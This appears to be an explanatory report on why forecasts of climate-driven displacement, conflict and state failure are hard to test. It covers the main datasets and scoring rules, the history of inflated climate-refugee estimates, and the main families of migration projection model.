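# Forecasting migration, conflict and state failure under climate stress, and why the forecasts are hard to test

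## What exactly is being forecast, and what would count as getting it right?

Forecasting the human response to climate stress means estimating how many people will leave home, where fighting will break out and which governments will lose control of their territory because of drought, heat, floods or rising seas. Aid agencies want these estimates a few months ahead, so that food and cash can arrive before a crisis peaks. Interior ministries want them for next year's asylum budget, and development banks and defence planners want them for 2050 or 2100. The trigger is often a climate shock, meaning a drought, flood, storm, heat wave or other marked departure from a place's usual weather. Such shocks happened long before the climate began to warm, so a forecast of how people will respond to a drought is not necessarily a forecast about climate change.

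Displacement, armed conflict and state failure each have more than one definition in use. Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on which one people apply when they count what happened.

### Counting people who move

Displacement is forced movement away from home, within a country or across a border, often for a short time. The standard source for movement within countries is the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which combines records from governments, UN agencies, charities and the media. It publishes two figures each year. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) gives 62.2 million forced movements in 2025, counting a person who fled three times as three movements. It also gives 82.2 million people living in displacement at the end of the year, including those who fled years ago and have not been able to return home.

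The two figures can differ widely. IDMC recorded 10 million conflict movements in Iran in 2025, almost a third of the world total, and all of them were temporary evacuations from Tehran. Yet Iran was not among the five countries with the most people still displaced by conflict in December. The figures can also move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, disaster movements fell by 35 per cent, while the number of people still displaced by disasters at the end of the year rose by 37 per cent. A forecast that disaster displacement would fall in 2025 would have been right if measured by movements but badly wrong if measured by the number of people still displaced.

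The disaster total includes evacuations that probably saved lives, so a high count can partly reflect better warning systems and is not always bad news. It also includes about 2.5 million movements due to earthquakes, tsunami alerts and volcanoes, which are unrelated to weather. Drought accounts for only 529,000 of the 29.9 million disaster movements, compared with 17.9 million for storms. That low figure may reflect how drought displaces people as much as its importance. A family that gives up after a third failed harvest has no clear date of displacement, and an official may well record its members as labour migrants.

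Displacement records are becoming less complete. In 2025 IDMC had less displacement data than before for 15 per cent of the countries it monitors, three times the share of the previous year. In Mozambique the last full survey of displaced people took place in March, and fighting between September and November then caused more than 235,000 further movements. A forecast that matched the true year-end number could easily look too high against the published one.

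For movement across borders, forecasters usually predict the number of asylum applications, which are formal requests for protection registered by governments. These counts are published often, which makes them attractive for short-range forecasting, but they cover only people who reached a country and applied there. One person can apply in two countries, and a closed border can halve the count without changing how many people want to flee. Climate change is not a ground for protection under the 1951 Refugee Convention, as the Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Migration 101* points out, so a farmer who flees a drought either applies on some other ground or is not counted.

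Most other migration goes unrecorded at the time. Demographers infer it, for example from the change in the number of foreign-born residents between two censuses, after allowing for births and deaths. A forecaster who tests a migration model on these estimates is therefore testing it partly against another model. Climate migration is even harder to measure. It is the difference, positive or negative, between the migration that occurs and the migration that would have occurred without climate change, so border records and censuses can't count it directly.

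### Counting wars

The standard source for defining armed conflict is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war if battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. It has separate categories for fighting between organised groups with no government involved (non-state conflict) and for deliberate attacks on civilians (one-sided violence), each with the same 25-death minimum.

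Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in a series that begins in 1946, and classed 13 of them as wars. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide. A yes-or-no forecast of conflict gives that war the same weight as a rebellion that killed 25 people, whereas the accuracy of a death toll forecast depends mostly on predicting a handful of wars.

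The threshold also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes, since a rebellion with 24 deaths one year and 26 the next goes from peace to conflict. Researchers who want finer detail use the programme's event data. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as a single incident of organised violence with at least one death, tied to a place and a date. Coders give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and they keep events from years in which a conflict stayed below 25 deaths.

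Matching fighting with rainfall requires knowing where the fighting took place. In the annual data on state-based conflict, however, "location" means the state being challenged. UCDP gives the example of the American conflict with al-Qaeda, whose location is the United States, though most of the fighting took place in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Merging rainfall data on this field would pair that war with American weather. The event data have coordinates, but where reports name only a province, coders use a representative point, typically its centre.

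ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) records single events and leaves users to decide which ones add up to a war. It sorts events into six types: battles, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, riots, protests, and "strategic developments" such as peace talks or the arrest of a leader. Under ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), no type of event needs a minimum number of deaths to be included. So if two herders' militias exchange fire over a well and nobody dies, ACLED can record a battle that Uppsala leaves out.

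In Mexico in 2021, the narrower definition produced the higher death toll. A critique from the ACLED side had contrasted ACLED's 6,739 civilian deaths with 28 in the Uppsala data. Öberg (2025) replied in *Measurement Sophistry* that the 28 covered only one-sided violence. Uppsala had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice the total that the critique implied for ACLED. It had left the status of nearly all the victims as "unknown" because coders could not tell civilians from gang members using the sources. Öberg directs the Uppsala programme and is hardly neutral, but his main point, that the two projects set out to measure different things, follows from their own rules.

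Neither project records every event. Öberg cites a comparison in Darfur in which none of the troop movements logged by a peacekeeping mission matched one in ACLED. Deaths are better documented, though still incompletely. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, surveyed Uppsala's coders and built a statistical model from their answers. They concluded that the recorded figures tend to be too low and that the published low and high estimates understate the uncertainty.

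### Counting failed states

The best-known dataset on state failure covers more than the collapse or severe breakdown of central authority, which is what most people mean by the term. It comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government and formerly called the State Failure Task Force. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) includes four kinds of event: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides or political mass murders, and "adverse regime changes".

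This dataset counts a conflict as a war if each side mobilises at least 1,000 people and the fighting causes at least 1,000 deaths overall, with more than 100 in at least one year. Uppsala also uses the word "war", but requires 1,000 deaths in a single calendar year. An adverse regime change usually means a fall of six points or more within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. A coup can therefore count as state failure even if the country's police, courts and tax offices keep working. Only about a third of the adverse regime changes involve a complete or nearly complete collapse of central authority, meaning that the government can provide essential services and security to less than half of its population and territory.

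Marshall and colleagues list 136 adverse regime changes between 1955 and 2018, or roughly two a year worldwide. The base rate, meaning how often an event happens across all cases, is therefore low. Low base rates make forecasts hard to judge, as the arithmetic below shows.

### One drought, three kinds of claim

In a hypothetical district, 100,000 people grow maize on rain alone, and this year's rains fail. All figures for the district are invented.

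"There is a 30 per cent chance that more than 5,000 people will leave the district by 31 December" is a forecast. It has a date and a probability, and in January somebody can count. (They will still have to agree whether a herder who left in June and came back in October is one of the 5,000.)

A projection describes what would happen if its assumptions held. An example is "If emissions stay high, the population doubles and nobody builds irrigation, 12,000 more people will leave by 2050 than would have left without climate change." Modellers call a fixed set of assumptions a scenario. If the government does build irrigation, that doesn't make the projection wrong, because it didn't cover that case. The World Bank's often-quoted figure of up to 216 million internal climate migrants by 2050 is a projection.

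"Of the 6,000 people who left last year, between 500 and 2,000 left because of climate change" is an attribution, an estimate of how much a cause contributed to something that has already happened. An analyst has to work out how much extra dryness climate change caused that season, and then how many people left because of it. The analyst can be quite sure that the drought drove out 3,000 people and still have little idea how much climate change contributed to the drought. Whether the estimate is of the effect of drought or of climate change, it rests on a counterfactual, how the district would have fared without that cause, which nobody can observe.

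### How a drought moves people, or keeps them where they are

Climate shocks displace people most directly by destroying their homes, as floods and storms do. Most of these people go back, and the Migration Policy Institute describes movement after disasters as mostly internal and mostly temporary. Drought rarely destroys houses, yet it forced more than a million Somalis to leave home in 2022, so shocks must also displace people in other ways.

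Weather can cause migration indirectly, most obviously by reducing farm income. A family with no maize to sell may send a son or daughter to the city to earn money, and may well give the reason as "work". In a 2021 study, only 6 per cent of migrant-sending households in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras cited environmental reasons, according to the Migration Policy Institute. This suggests that weather is seldom the main motive, but it doesn't rule out weather as an indirect cause.

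Higher food prices spread the harm to people who own no land. If the district's harvest fails and grain from elsewhere arrives late or at a high cost, labourers and townspeople pay more for bread just as farm work becomes scarce. Some leave and some protest. Farmers in the next valley, if it rained there, may have their best year in a decade and see no reason to leave.

Drought can also weaken a government by cutting tax revenue just when the state has to pay for relief. Unpaid police are poor at settling quarrels over wells or keeping armed groups out, and young men without a harvest are cheaper for those groups to recruit. Fighting may then push out people whom the drought alone would not have moved, or it may close the road they would have taken. A capable government can interrupt this process early by handing out food or cash, so that fewer people need to leave.

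The routes described so far mostly increase migration, but the last one reduces it. Moving costs money, and a drought uses up the savings and kills the livestock that would have paid for it. Researchers call the result immobility, and use the term "trapped populations" for people who stay because a shock has removed their means of leaving. The Migration Policy Institute warns that the most vulnerable people may end up with the fewest options to move or adapt.

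The two directions can cancel out. Suppose the driest corner of the district has 700 poor households and 300 better-off ones. In a normal year, 5 per cent of the poor households and 10 per cent of the better-off ones leave, 65 in all. The drought cuts departures among the poor to 2 per cent and raises them among the better-off to 18 per cent, so 68 households leave. A forecaster who predicted "no change" would score very well but miss both the 24 additional departures among the better-off and the 21 poor households that would have left in a normal year and no longer could.

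### Keeping score

A forecast should beat a benchmark, which is a simple rule such as "the same as last year". OECD's *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness* recommends comparing a model with a benchmark on data that the modeller has set aside, for example the last five observations. This is an out-of-sample test. It is also a hindcast if the modeller builds the model using only earlier data and then uses it to predict a later period whose outcome is already known. A close fit to the data used to build the model proves much less, because a model with enough adjustable parts can fit noise.

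The simplest measure of accuracy for forecasts of numbers of people is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. Suppose a model predicts 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 departures from the district over three years, and the true numbers are 4,500, 4,800 and 9,000. The misses are 500, 200 and 3,000, so the mean absolute error is 1,233. If 4,200 people left in the year before, predicting "same as last year" each time would have missed by 300, 300 and 4,200, for an average of 1,600. The model's average error is nearly a quarter lower, but its forecast was a third too low in the third year, when departures nearly doubled and accuracy mattered most.

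For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Scores range from zero, which is perfect, to one, the worst possible. Here are five invented districts in drought, with a model's probability that each will see an armed conflict within a year. The benchmark gives every district the base rate of 20 per cent, based on past droughts.

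| District | Model's probability | Conflict? | Model's squared error | Base-rate squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.40 | no | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.10 | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | no | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The model's score is less than half the benchmark's. But if the one conflict had occurred in E instead of A, the model's average would be 0.27, while the benchmark's would still be 0.16. Five cases are far too few to tell whether a model's score reflects skill or luck.

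If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a squared-error score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging always worsens the expected score.

The OECD guide treats a score below 0.25 as a sign of skill, because always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. For rare events, that threshold is far too easy to meet. If conflict strikes 4 districts in 100, a forecaster who gives every district a zero probability of conflict scores 0.04 without predicting any of the conflicts.

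Calibration is a separate check of whether, for example, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. For forecasts given as ranges, the OECD would expect about five out of ten outcomes to fall inside the 50 per cent ranges and eight inside the 80 per cent ranges. Ranges that are too narrow leave governments unprepared, and ranges that are too wide make them spend money preparing for too many outcomes. Good calibration is not enough by itself. The base-rate forecast in the table may be perfectly calibrated over the years, but it does not help decide which district should get the aid.

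Some forecasts give a whole distribution: so much chance of 2,000 departures, so much of 4,000, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to these:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the number will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 below the true number and 1 at or above it. The score adds up the squared differences between the two over every possible x. It is measured in people, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. If 6,000 people leave, a forecast of exactly 4,000 scores 2,000. A forecast that gives equal chances to 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 has the same average but scores 1,111, because it gave some probability to the true number. If 4,000 had left, the single-number forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the other 444.

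### Causing and predicting

Once we have a score, we can distinguish the claim that drought raises the risk of conflict from the similar-sounding claim that knowing about the drought improves the prediction.

Suppose that the yearly risk of conflict in a district is 4 per cent without drought and 6 per cent with it, that the whole difference is causal, and that drought strikes one year in five. Drought then raises the risk by half, which is a large effect and a good reason to invest in wells. Suppose also that two forecasters make predictions for a great many districts. One ignores the weather, predicts 4.4 per cent everywhere, and gets a Brier score of 0.04206. The other knows exactly where the droughts are, predicts 6 per cent there and 4 per cent elsewhere, and gets 0.04200. Perfect knowledge of drought improves the score by only about 0.15 per cent, because most droughts bring no conflict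 and most conflicts start without a drought.

If 4.4 per cent of districts had a conflict last year and seven in ten of those have one again this year, a forecaster who looks only at last year's list lowers the score to about 0.022, a cut of nearly half, without knowing why any of the conflicts began.

Drought data may also add little to a forecast because other data already reflect the drought's effect. A forecaster who knows this week's maize price in the district market can infer a good deal about the harvest without rainfall data. Some excellent predictors also play no part in causing what they predict. For example, a surge in sales of bus tickets out of the district will forecast departures better than any climate model, even though the sales are not why people want to leave.

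## What became of the early predictions of climate refugees?

Many of the large estimates of climate migration trace back to Norman Myers, a British environmental scientist. From the 1990s onwards, he estimated that global warming could uproot 150 to 200 million people by the middle of this century. He also predicted 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, which is one of the few large forecasts in this field whose date has passed.

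### Where the numbers came from

The term "environmental refugees" predates the forecasts of their numbers. In 1985 the Egyptian scientist Essam El-Hinnawi wrote a report called *Environmental Refugees* for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). He applied the term to people forced out of their traditional habitat, temporarily or permanently, by a marked natural or man-made environmental disruption that endangered their lives or seriously harmed their quality of life. An earthquake or a chemical leak would qualify, so the term had no particular connection to global warming.

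In a 1993 article in the journal *BioScience*, Myers forecast 150 million environmental refugees in a warmer world. Two years later, he and Jennifer Kent estimated in a report that there were already about 25 million. According to *Climate change and forced migration* (Brown 2007), a background paper for the UN's Human Development Report, this figure covered people driven out by pollution, land degradation, droughts and natural disasters. Myers thought the total could double to about 50 million by 2010, which implies growth of nearly 5 per cent a year.

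Norman Myers reached the figure for 2050 by a different method. In a 2002 article for the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, he counted the people sea-level rise could put at risk: 73 million in China, 26 million in Bangladesh, 20 million in India, 12 million in Egypt and 31 million elsewhere, or 162 million in all. He then added at least 50 million at severe risk from drought and other climate disruption. The total of 212 million became "up to 200 million".

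These are people *at risk*, and Myers had no separate step for estimating how many of them would leave. Robert McLeman, a Canadian geographer, described the method fairly sympathetically to Fitch (2020), in *Predictions of mass-migration due to climate change are rife*. He said Myers took rough estimates of how many people lived in a place and how many were already moving, and asked what the increase would be if things continued. Stephen Castles, a migration scholar at Oxford, was harsher, saying that Myers had found the areas a given sea-level rise would affect and assumed that everyone there would migrate.

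A hypothetical delta shows how far off a forecast can be if it counts everyone exposed as a refugee. Ten million people live on the delta's low ground, and demographers expect that population to grow by half by 2050. Multiplying exposure by growth gives 15 million refugees. But suppose embankments protect 9 million of them. Of the other 6 million, suppose a third leave and the rest raise their houses, switch crops or can't afford to go. Then 2 million people move, and the forecast was seven and a half times the actual number.

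Protection varies greatly in practice. Brown compares two storms. A cyclone that hit Bangladesh in 1991 killed at least 138,000 people and left as many as 10 million homeless. Hurricane Andrew, which was stronger, hit the United States the following year and killed 65.

The political scientist François Gemenne reviewed the published estimates in *Why the numbers don't add up* (2011). He found that many forecasters besides Myers had generally counted the people living in regions at risk rather than those who could be expected to migrate. They had also made little allowance for people's ability to adapt.

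Myers told Brown that he had used the best data available, but that his estimate had still required some "heroic extrapolations". In 1993 he had argued that even if his total were too high by a third, or 50 million people, the problem would still be unprecedented. That is true, but a method that leaves out adaptation can easily be wrong by much more than a third.

Others repeated the number without its caveats, and its meaning changed. In 2005 Myers wrote that as many as 200 million people could be "overtaken by" disrupted monsoons, droughts and coastal flooding, which is close to saying that they would be exposed to these events. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants?* (2011) quotes that sentence with "[displaced]" in place of "overtaken". In a 2009 paper, the charity Oxfam said that 200 million people might be on the move *each year* by 2050, which would come to 2 billion movements over a decade.

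Brown wrote that 200 million had become the accepted figure for climate refugees by 2007, and that both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the British government's Stern Review had cited it. Fitch points out that the IPCC's own report on climate impacts that year called estimates of this kind "at best, guesswork".

### Fifty million by 2010

In October 2005 a research institute of the United Nations University warned that the world should prepare for 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. The UN Environment Programme's website also carried a map, drawn by the newspaper *Le Monde diplomatique*, of the places climate change was likely to hit. A note on the map said climate refugees would come mainly from developing countries.

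In the spring of 2011 the journalist Gavin Atkins asked where these refugees were. He compared the map with recent census results and found that several of the marked places were among the fastest-growing in the world. UNEP took the map down. A UNEP spokesman said, "It is not a UNEP prediction" (Bojanowski, 2011, *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees*).

The spokesman was partly right, since the number was Myers's, and Brown attributes the 2005 warning to the university alone. But Bojanowski attributes the warning to both UNEP and the university, and UNEP had published the map. Deleting the map was a poor way to clear this up, and Carbon Brief judged that it had made the story bigger.

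The census evidence is weaker than it looks, because a population can grow even while many people leave. Suppose a threatened coast has 1 million people. Over ten years, births exceed deaths by 250,000, and 100,000 people leave because of floods. The next census counts 1.15 million people, 15 per cent more than before, even though the number who left equals a tenth of the original population.

A census can also miss movement when people flee a flood and return within months, or when newcomers looking for work replace those who left for good. Ingrid Boas, a Dutch researcher who did fieldwork in Bangladesh, told Fitch about families who repeatedly lose their houses to erosion and move a few metres inland. These families may never leave their census district.

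Atkins's comparison is evidence against reading the map as a prediction that the marked areas would soon empty out. But to show whether climate stress had pushed people out, he would have needed to know how many people left those areas and to estimate how many would have left anyway.

When the BBC's statistics programme *More or Less* took up the dispute, Myers stood by his figure of 50 million, calling it "very cautious" and saying he had interviewed governments, agencies and scientists and visited refugee camps. Castles told the programme that the figure was "absolute nonsense" and that there was no evidence of climate change forcing anything like that many people to move. Neither could point to an official count. Brown had noted in 2007 that no institution was responsible for collecting data on such people.

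Records of disaster displacement offer a rough substitute, but whether the forecast looks accurate depends entirely on how one uses them. A refugee specialist told Carbon Brief that sudden disasters displaced at least 36 million people in 2008, more than 20 million of them because of the weather. Oxfam's *Forced from Home* gives a similar average for the following decade, more than 20 million people a year. At that rate, weather disasters caused about 100 million movements in the five years between the UN university's warning and the end of 2010, so by this measure the forecast was too low by half.

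A refugee, though, is usually someone who is still away from home. Oxfam roughly estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the people displaced by extreme weather in 2018 were still out of their homes at the end of the year (World Economic Forum, 2019). If the same share held in 2010, 2 to 4 million people displaced by that year's weather disasters were still displaced in December, and the forecast was 12 to 25 times too high. Counting people still displaced from earlier years, or by drought, would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

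Neither calculation shows how many of these people moved because of *climate change*. The term "climate refugees", which journalists and bloggers were using by 2011, requires that link, while El-Hinnawi's broader definition also covers people who moved for other environmental reasons.

### The Pentagon's cold Europe

In 2003 two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, wrote *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security* for the Pentagon. They supposed that the ocean circulation that carries heat towards northern Europe would collapse around 2010, as it may have done about 8,200 years ago. In their scenario, by 2020 northern Europe has turned cold and dry, harvests have failed, Scandinavians are moving south, and rich countries are fortifying their borders while others fight over food and water.

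Schwartz and Randall wrote that their scenario was plausible, though not the most likely future, and that defence planners should think about it. In February 2004 the *Observer* said a secret report had warned of a "Siberian" climate in Britain by 2020.

Schwartz and Randall were describing a scenario. They never said that the circulation would collapse or gave a probability that it would, so their account failed completely only if it is read as a forecast. Whether Scandinavians would have moved south after a collapse is untested, because the collapse did not happen. A British Ministry of Defence study also described a scenario, in which abrupt climate change would lead to "societal collapse" and "mega-migration". The British charity Christian Aid quoted that study in *Human tide* (2007), a report predicting what would happen on current trends.

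### How the number reached a billion

That prediction was that a further 1 billion people would be forced from their homes between 2007 and 2050, from all causes. Christian Aid set out the sum:

| Cause | People displaced, 2007–2050 |
|---|---|
| Development projects such as dams and mines | 645 million |
| Climate change, including floods, droughts and famines | 250 million |
| Conflict and extreme human rights abuses | 50 million |
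| Natural disasters | 50 million |
| Flight abroad as recognised refugees | 5 million |
| Total | 1,000 million |

Christian Aid attributed a quarter of its total, 250 million people, to climate change. Nearly two-thirds of the total assumes that construction and similar projects would keep displacing 15 million people a year for 43 years. Christian Aid acknowledged that the existing estimates of climate displacement were more than ten years old and "widely disputed". Its own climate figure is not far above Myers's 200 million.

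The distinction between causes soon disappeared. Christian Aid's *World facing worst migration crisis*, the press release for the report, predicted that a billion people would leave home "as the effects of climate change deepen" an already growing migration crisis. Oil Change International's *One Billion To Be Displaced By Climate Change* (2007) went further and attributed all the displacement to climate change in its headline, although its text still mentioned conflict and large development projects.

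Two years later, the billion appeared in a policy brief from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), an intergovernmental agency. *Migration, Climate Change and the Environment* (2009) gave forecasts ranging from 25 million to 1 billion for the number of people who would have to move by 2050 because of climate change and environmental degradation. IOM named no source for the upper figure. Christian Aid's total is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference. IOM attributed the fortyfold spread mainly to differences between emissions scenarios. If the billion did come from Christian Aid, most of the spread comes from counting people displaced by dams, mines and roads.

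Publications kept repeating the range. ReliefWeb's 2017 article *Climate Migrants Might Reach One Billion by 2050* credits it to a 2015 United Nations University study. On 27 October 2026, Oxfam's *Ultra-rich 0.1% produce more carbon pollution than nearly half of humanity* used it to say that the climate crisis could displace as many as 1 billion people, around 10 per cent of the world's population, by 2050.

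That press release announced *Disaster Divide* (Lawson, Nilsson Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study chiefly about the emissions of the very rich and the profits they make from disasters. Some of the coverage led with displacement instead. Oxfam Ireland's *Ordinary families are paying the price while world's richest drive climate crisis* (2026) opens with the figure of one billion, and Costa's report in the *Irish Examiner*, *One in 10 of the world's population could be displaced* (2026), puts the displacement figure in its headline.

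Oxfam's notes to editors credit the billion to IOM, though a reader could easily take it for a finding of the new research. The notes link to a reference work that IOM (2014) had published twelve years earlier. In its foreword, IOM's director general at the time wrote that environmental and climatic factors are often difficult to isolate. On its website, IOM has answered a question about the size of the problem with the sentence "There are no reliable estimates of climate change induced migration."

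The other very large figure of recent years, 1.2 billion people by 2050, comes from the first *Ecological Threat Register*, which the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, published in 2020. The institute identified 31 countries that it thought lacked the resilience to withstand the ecological threats they faced, such as water stress, food shortages and natural disasters. About 1.2 billion people live in those countries. The institute took the same shortcut as Myers, but used the populations of entire countries instead of those of coasts and drylands.

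How extreme the 1.2 billion figure is depends on what it counts, as with the 50 million. Fitch reports that the register also listed 288 million displacements by natural disasters since 2008, or about 24 million a year. Thirty more years at that pace would bring some 720 million movements, many of them short and many by the same people. Reaching 1.2 billion movements by 2050 would take a faster but still conceivable pace. If the figure instead counts people living away from home in 2050, it is more than 14 times the 82 million whom IDMC counted as internally displaced by conflict or disasters at the end of 2025.

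### The case for sounding the alarm

Those who published these numbers often had a purpose other than accuracy. Christian Aid called its report a "stark warning" and said repeatedly that the crisis would come "unless urgent action is taken". People who issue such warnings hope that action will prevent what they predict. Brown, who was sceptical of the estimates, conceded that politicians and officials are hard to persuade without "concrete figures".

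Myers's figure of 200 million for 2050 may also prove more accurate than his method justified. McLeman told Fitch that he had first thought it a little alarmist but was starting to agree with it as the years passed. The World Bank's modelled projection of up to 216 million migrants is similar, but it counts only people who move within their own countries, and two rough estimates can agree by chance.

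The defence that the warning worked does not fit the forecast of 50 million climate refugees well. If governments had heeded the warning of 2005 and kept people safe in their homes, those who issued it could have claimed a success in 2011, but Myers instead said that the number was right.

Hannah Smith, the refugee specialist who spoke to Carbon Brief, doubted that alarm leads to action. She thought the argument over totals drew attention away from protecting the people who do move, most of whom stay in their own countries. Failed predictions also give climate sceptics something to attack, as one did for several weeks in 2011. An aid agency deciding how many tents to buy can't do much with a range from 25 million to 1 billion. Myers could have warned that about 200 million people would be living in places at serious risk by 2050, which is alarming enough and is roughly what his calculations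 supported.

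## How do models project climate migration to 2050 and beyond?

Myers did not estimate how many of the people at risk would leave. Many later models do, by simulating the same future with and without climate change and treating the difference in movement as climate migration. According to *Modeling climate migration* (Beyer, Schewe and Abel, 2023), this avoids having to determine how much the climate influenced each person's decision to go. But both runs are simulations, so the result depends on the model's rules for who moves.

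*Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action* (Ober et al., 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, identifies four dominant approaches: gravity, general equilibrium, agent-based and econometric models.

### Gravity models: two maps of the same country

Gravity models adapt Newton's law, in which the pull between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with distance. They treat population as the mass, so people tend to move towards crowded places, and towards near ones more than far ones. *The Groundswell Climate-Migration Modeling Project* describes how Groundswell, the World Bank project that produced the figure of 216 million, started from an existing gravity model that projected where people would live. The project then added climate impacts.

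The model divides a country into small cells. In simplified form, the attractiveness of cell i is

Aᵢ × Σⱼ Pⱼ^α × e^(−β·dᵢⱼ)

Pⱼ is the population of each surrounding cell j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance to it. α sets how strongly populous cells attract people, and β sets how fast that attraction fades with distance. Aᵢ stands for local conditions. Modellers calibrate the equation on past censuses and then adjust Aᵢ where other models project worse conditions. *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement, Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) included three impacts: water scarcity, lower crop productivity, and sea-level rise with storm surge.

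In a simplified example, a country has a million people in 2050, and the model distributes them in proportion to each area's attractiveness score. Without climate change, the coast scores 30, the uplands 20 and the capital 50, so they have 300,000, 200,000 and 500,000 people respectively. If sea-level rise cuts the coast's score to 20, the scores total 90, and the model places about 222,000 people on the coast, 222,000 in the uplands and 556,000 in the capital. The coast then has about 78,000 fewer people than it would without climate change, and this difference is the projected number of climate migrants.

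The model does not track individual migrants. *How well can we predict climate migration?* (Schewel, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cell's population depends on births and deaths as well as migration. Climate change affects both birth and death rates, yet many gravity models hold them constant.

The difference between the two maps also doesn't show whether climate change made people move more or less. Suppose that 50,000 upland farmers would move to the capital without climate change, but that failed harvests leave them too poor to go. The map with climate change then has 50,000 more people in the uplands and 50,000 fewer in the capital. Anyone who compares only the maps will count 50,000 climate migrants, even though these farmers stayed at home.

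Groundswell's 216 million is the top of the range in its most pessimistic scenario. That is about 3 per cent of the population of the six regions covered, according to the World Bank's *Internal Climate Migration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2021), though the share in North Africa could reach 9 per cent. For the bottom of the range, in the most climate-friendly scenario, State of the Planet (2021), the Columbia Climate School's news site, gives 48 million, while Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives 44 million.

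The true uncertainty is wider than that. Beyer, Schewe and Abel note that Groundswell's uncertainty intervals reflect only one of several inputs, and leave out both the uncertainty in the model's parameters and how well it fits the data. They also note that more warming increased projected climate migration in African countries in Groundswell but reduced it in its successor, the Africa Climate Mobility Model, which uses a similar method.

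### General equilibrium models: choosing where to live

Economists usually start from an individual's choice. In a random utility model, each person compares the value of staying with the value of every other place, and adds a personal preference that the modeller can't see. Under a standard assumption about those preferences, the share of people who choose place d is

e^(V_d) / Σₖ e^(V_k)

V_d is the value of place d to a typical person, including the income available there and the cost of moving. A general equilibrium model also lets the economy respond. If heat lowers harvests, farm wages fall, some workers move to the city, and their arrival changes wages there.

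In *Climate Change, Inequality, and Human Migration*, Burzyński, Deuster and colleagues (2022) built such a model with millions of cells, each 5 km by 5 km. Temperature, sea level and natural disasters alter how productive each cell is and how pleasant it is to live in. They calibrated the model on international counts of migrants, census samples and population maps.

In an example of the choice equation with invented numbers, a thousand villagers can stay, move to a nearby city or go abroad, and the three options have e^V values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. About 90 people move to the city and 9 go abroad. If heat lowers the value (V) of village life by 0.2, those numbers rise to 108 and 11. But if heat also lowers the value of city life by 0.3, only 82 people move to the city, while 11 still go abroad. In that case, climate change reduces migration within the country and increases migration out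 of it.

In the median projection by Burzyński and colleagues, climate change permanently relocates 62 million people of working age over this century. They consider massive international flows unlikely unless an extremely pessimistic climate scenario coincides with very permissive migration policies. An earlier working paper version of the study (Burzynski, Deuster and colleagues, 2019) projected 200 to 300 million climate migrants of all ages. The two figures cover different age groups, but if at least half the migrants in the working paper were of working age, the published estimate is more than a third lower.

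### Agent-based models: rules for simulated households

An agent-based model simulates individuals or households and gives each one a rule for deciding whether to move. The agents can react to one another, so the modeller can study effects such as how one neighbour's departure makes the next more likely. Schewel and colleagues write that the rules typically come from household surveys, preferably ones that return to the same families, and that these models work best for small areas such as a village or city.

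Smirnov and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to the whole world, with drought as the only climate stress. Their agents are satisficers, meaning they accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A farmer, for example, stays as long as conditions at home are tolerable, even if life would be better elsewhere. The study compares a high-emissions scenario with a more moderate one at the end of this century, so it estimates the extra migration from more severe warming rather than the total from climate change.

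A modeller who lacks survey data for most of the world has to assume some of the numbers in the model's rules. One such number in this study is the maximum probability that an agent migrates. Schewe and Beyer (2025) report in *The magnitude of climate change-induced migration* that raising it from the lowest value Smirnov and colleagues tried to the highest makes the results three to five times larger. This happens because the maximum limits how many people can leave. If 100,000 people face severe drought, a maximum of 2 per cent a year allows at most 2,000 migrants in that year, while 10 per cent allows up to 10,000.

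### Panel regressions: extending the past

A panel regression uses records of the same countries over many years to estimate how migration varies with the weather. In the working paper *Climate Variability and Worldwide Migration*, Cattaneo, Massetti and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of emigration from each country to every other, using ten-year averages of temperature, rainfall, drought and extreme rain in the country of origin. They then combined these estimates with projected changes in climate and population. In their projections, global emigration increases by 73 to 91 million in the 2030s and by 83 to 102 million in the 2040s. These figures include the effect of population growth, so not all of the increase is climate migration.

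Economists call this kind of regression a gravity model too, because it includes population and distance. It explains recorded or estimated flows between pairs of countries, whereas Groundswell compares population maps.

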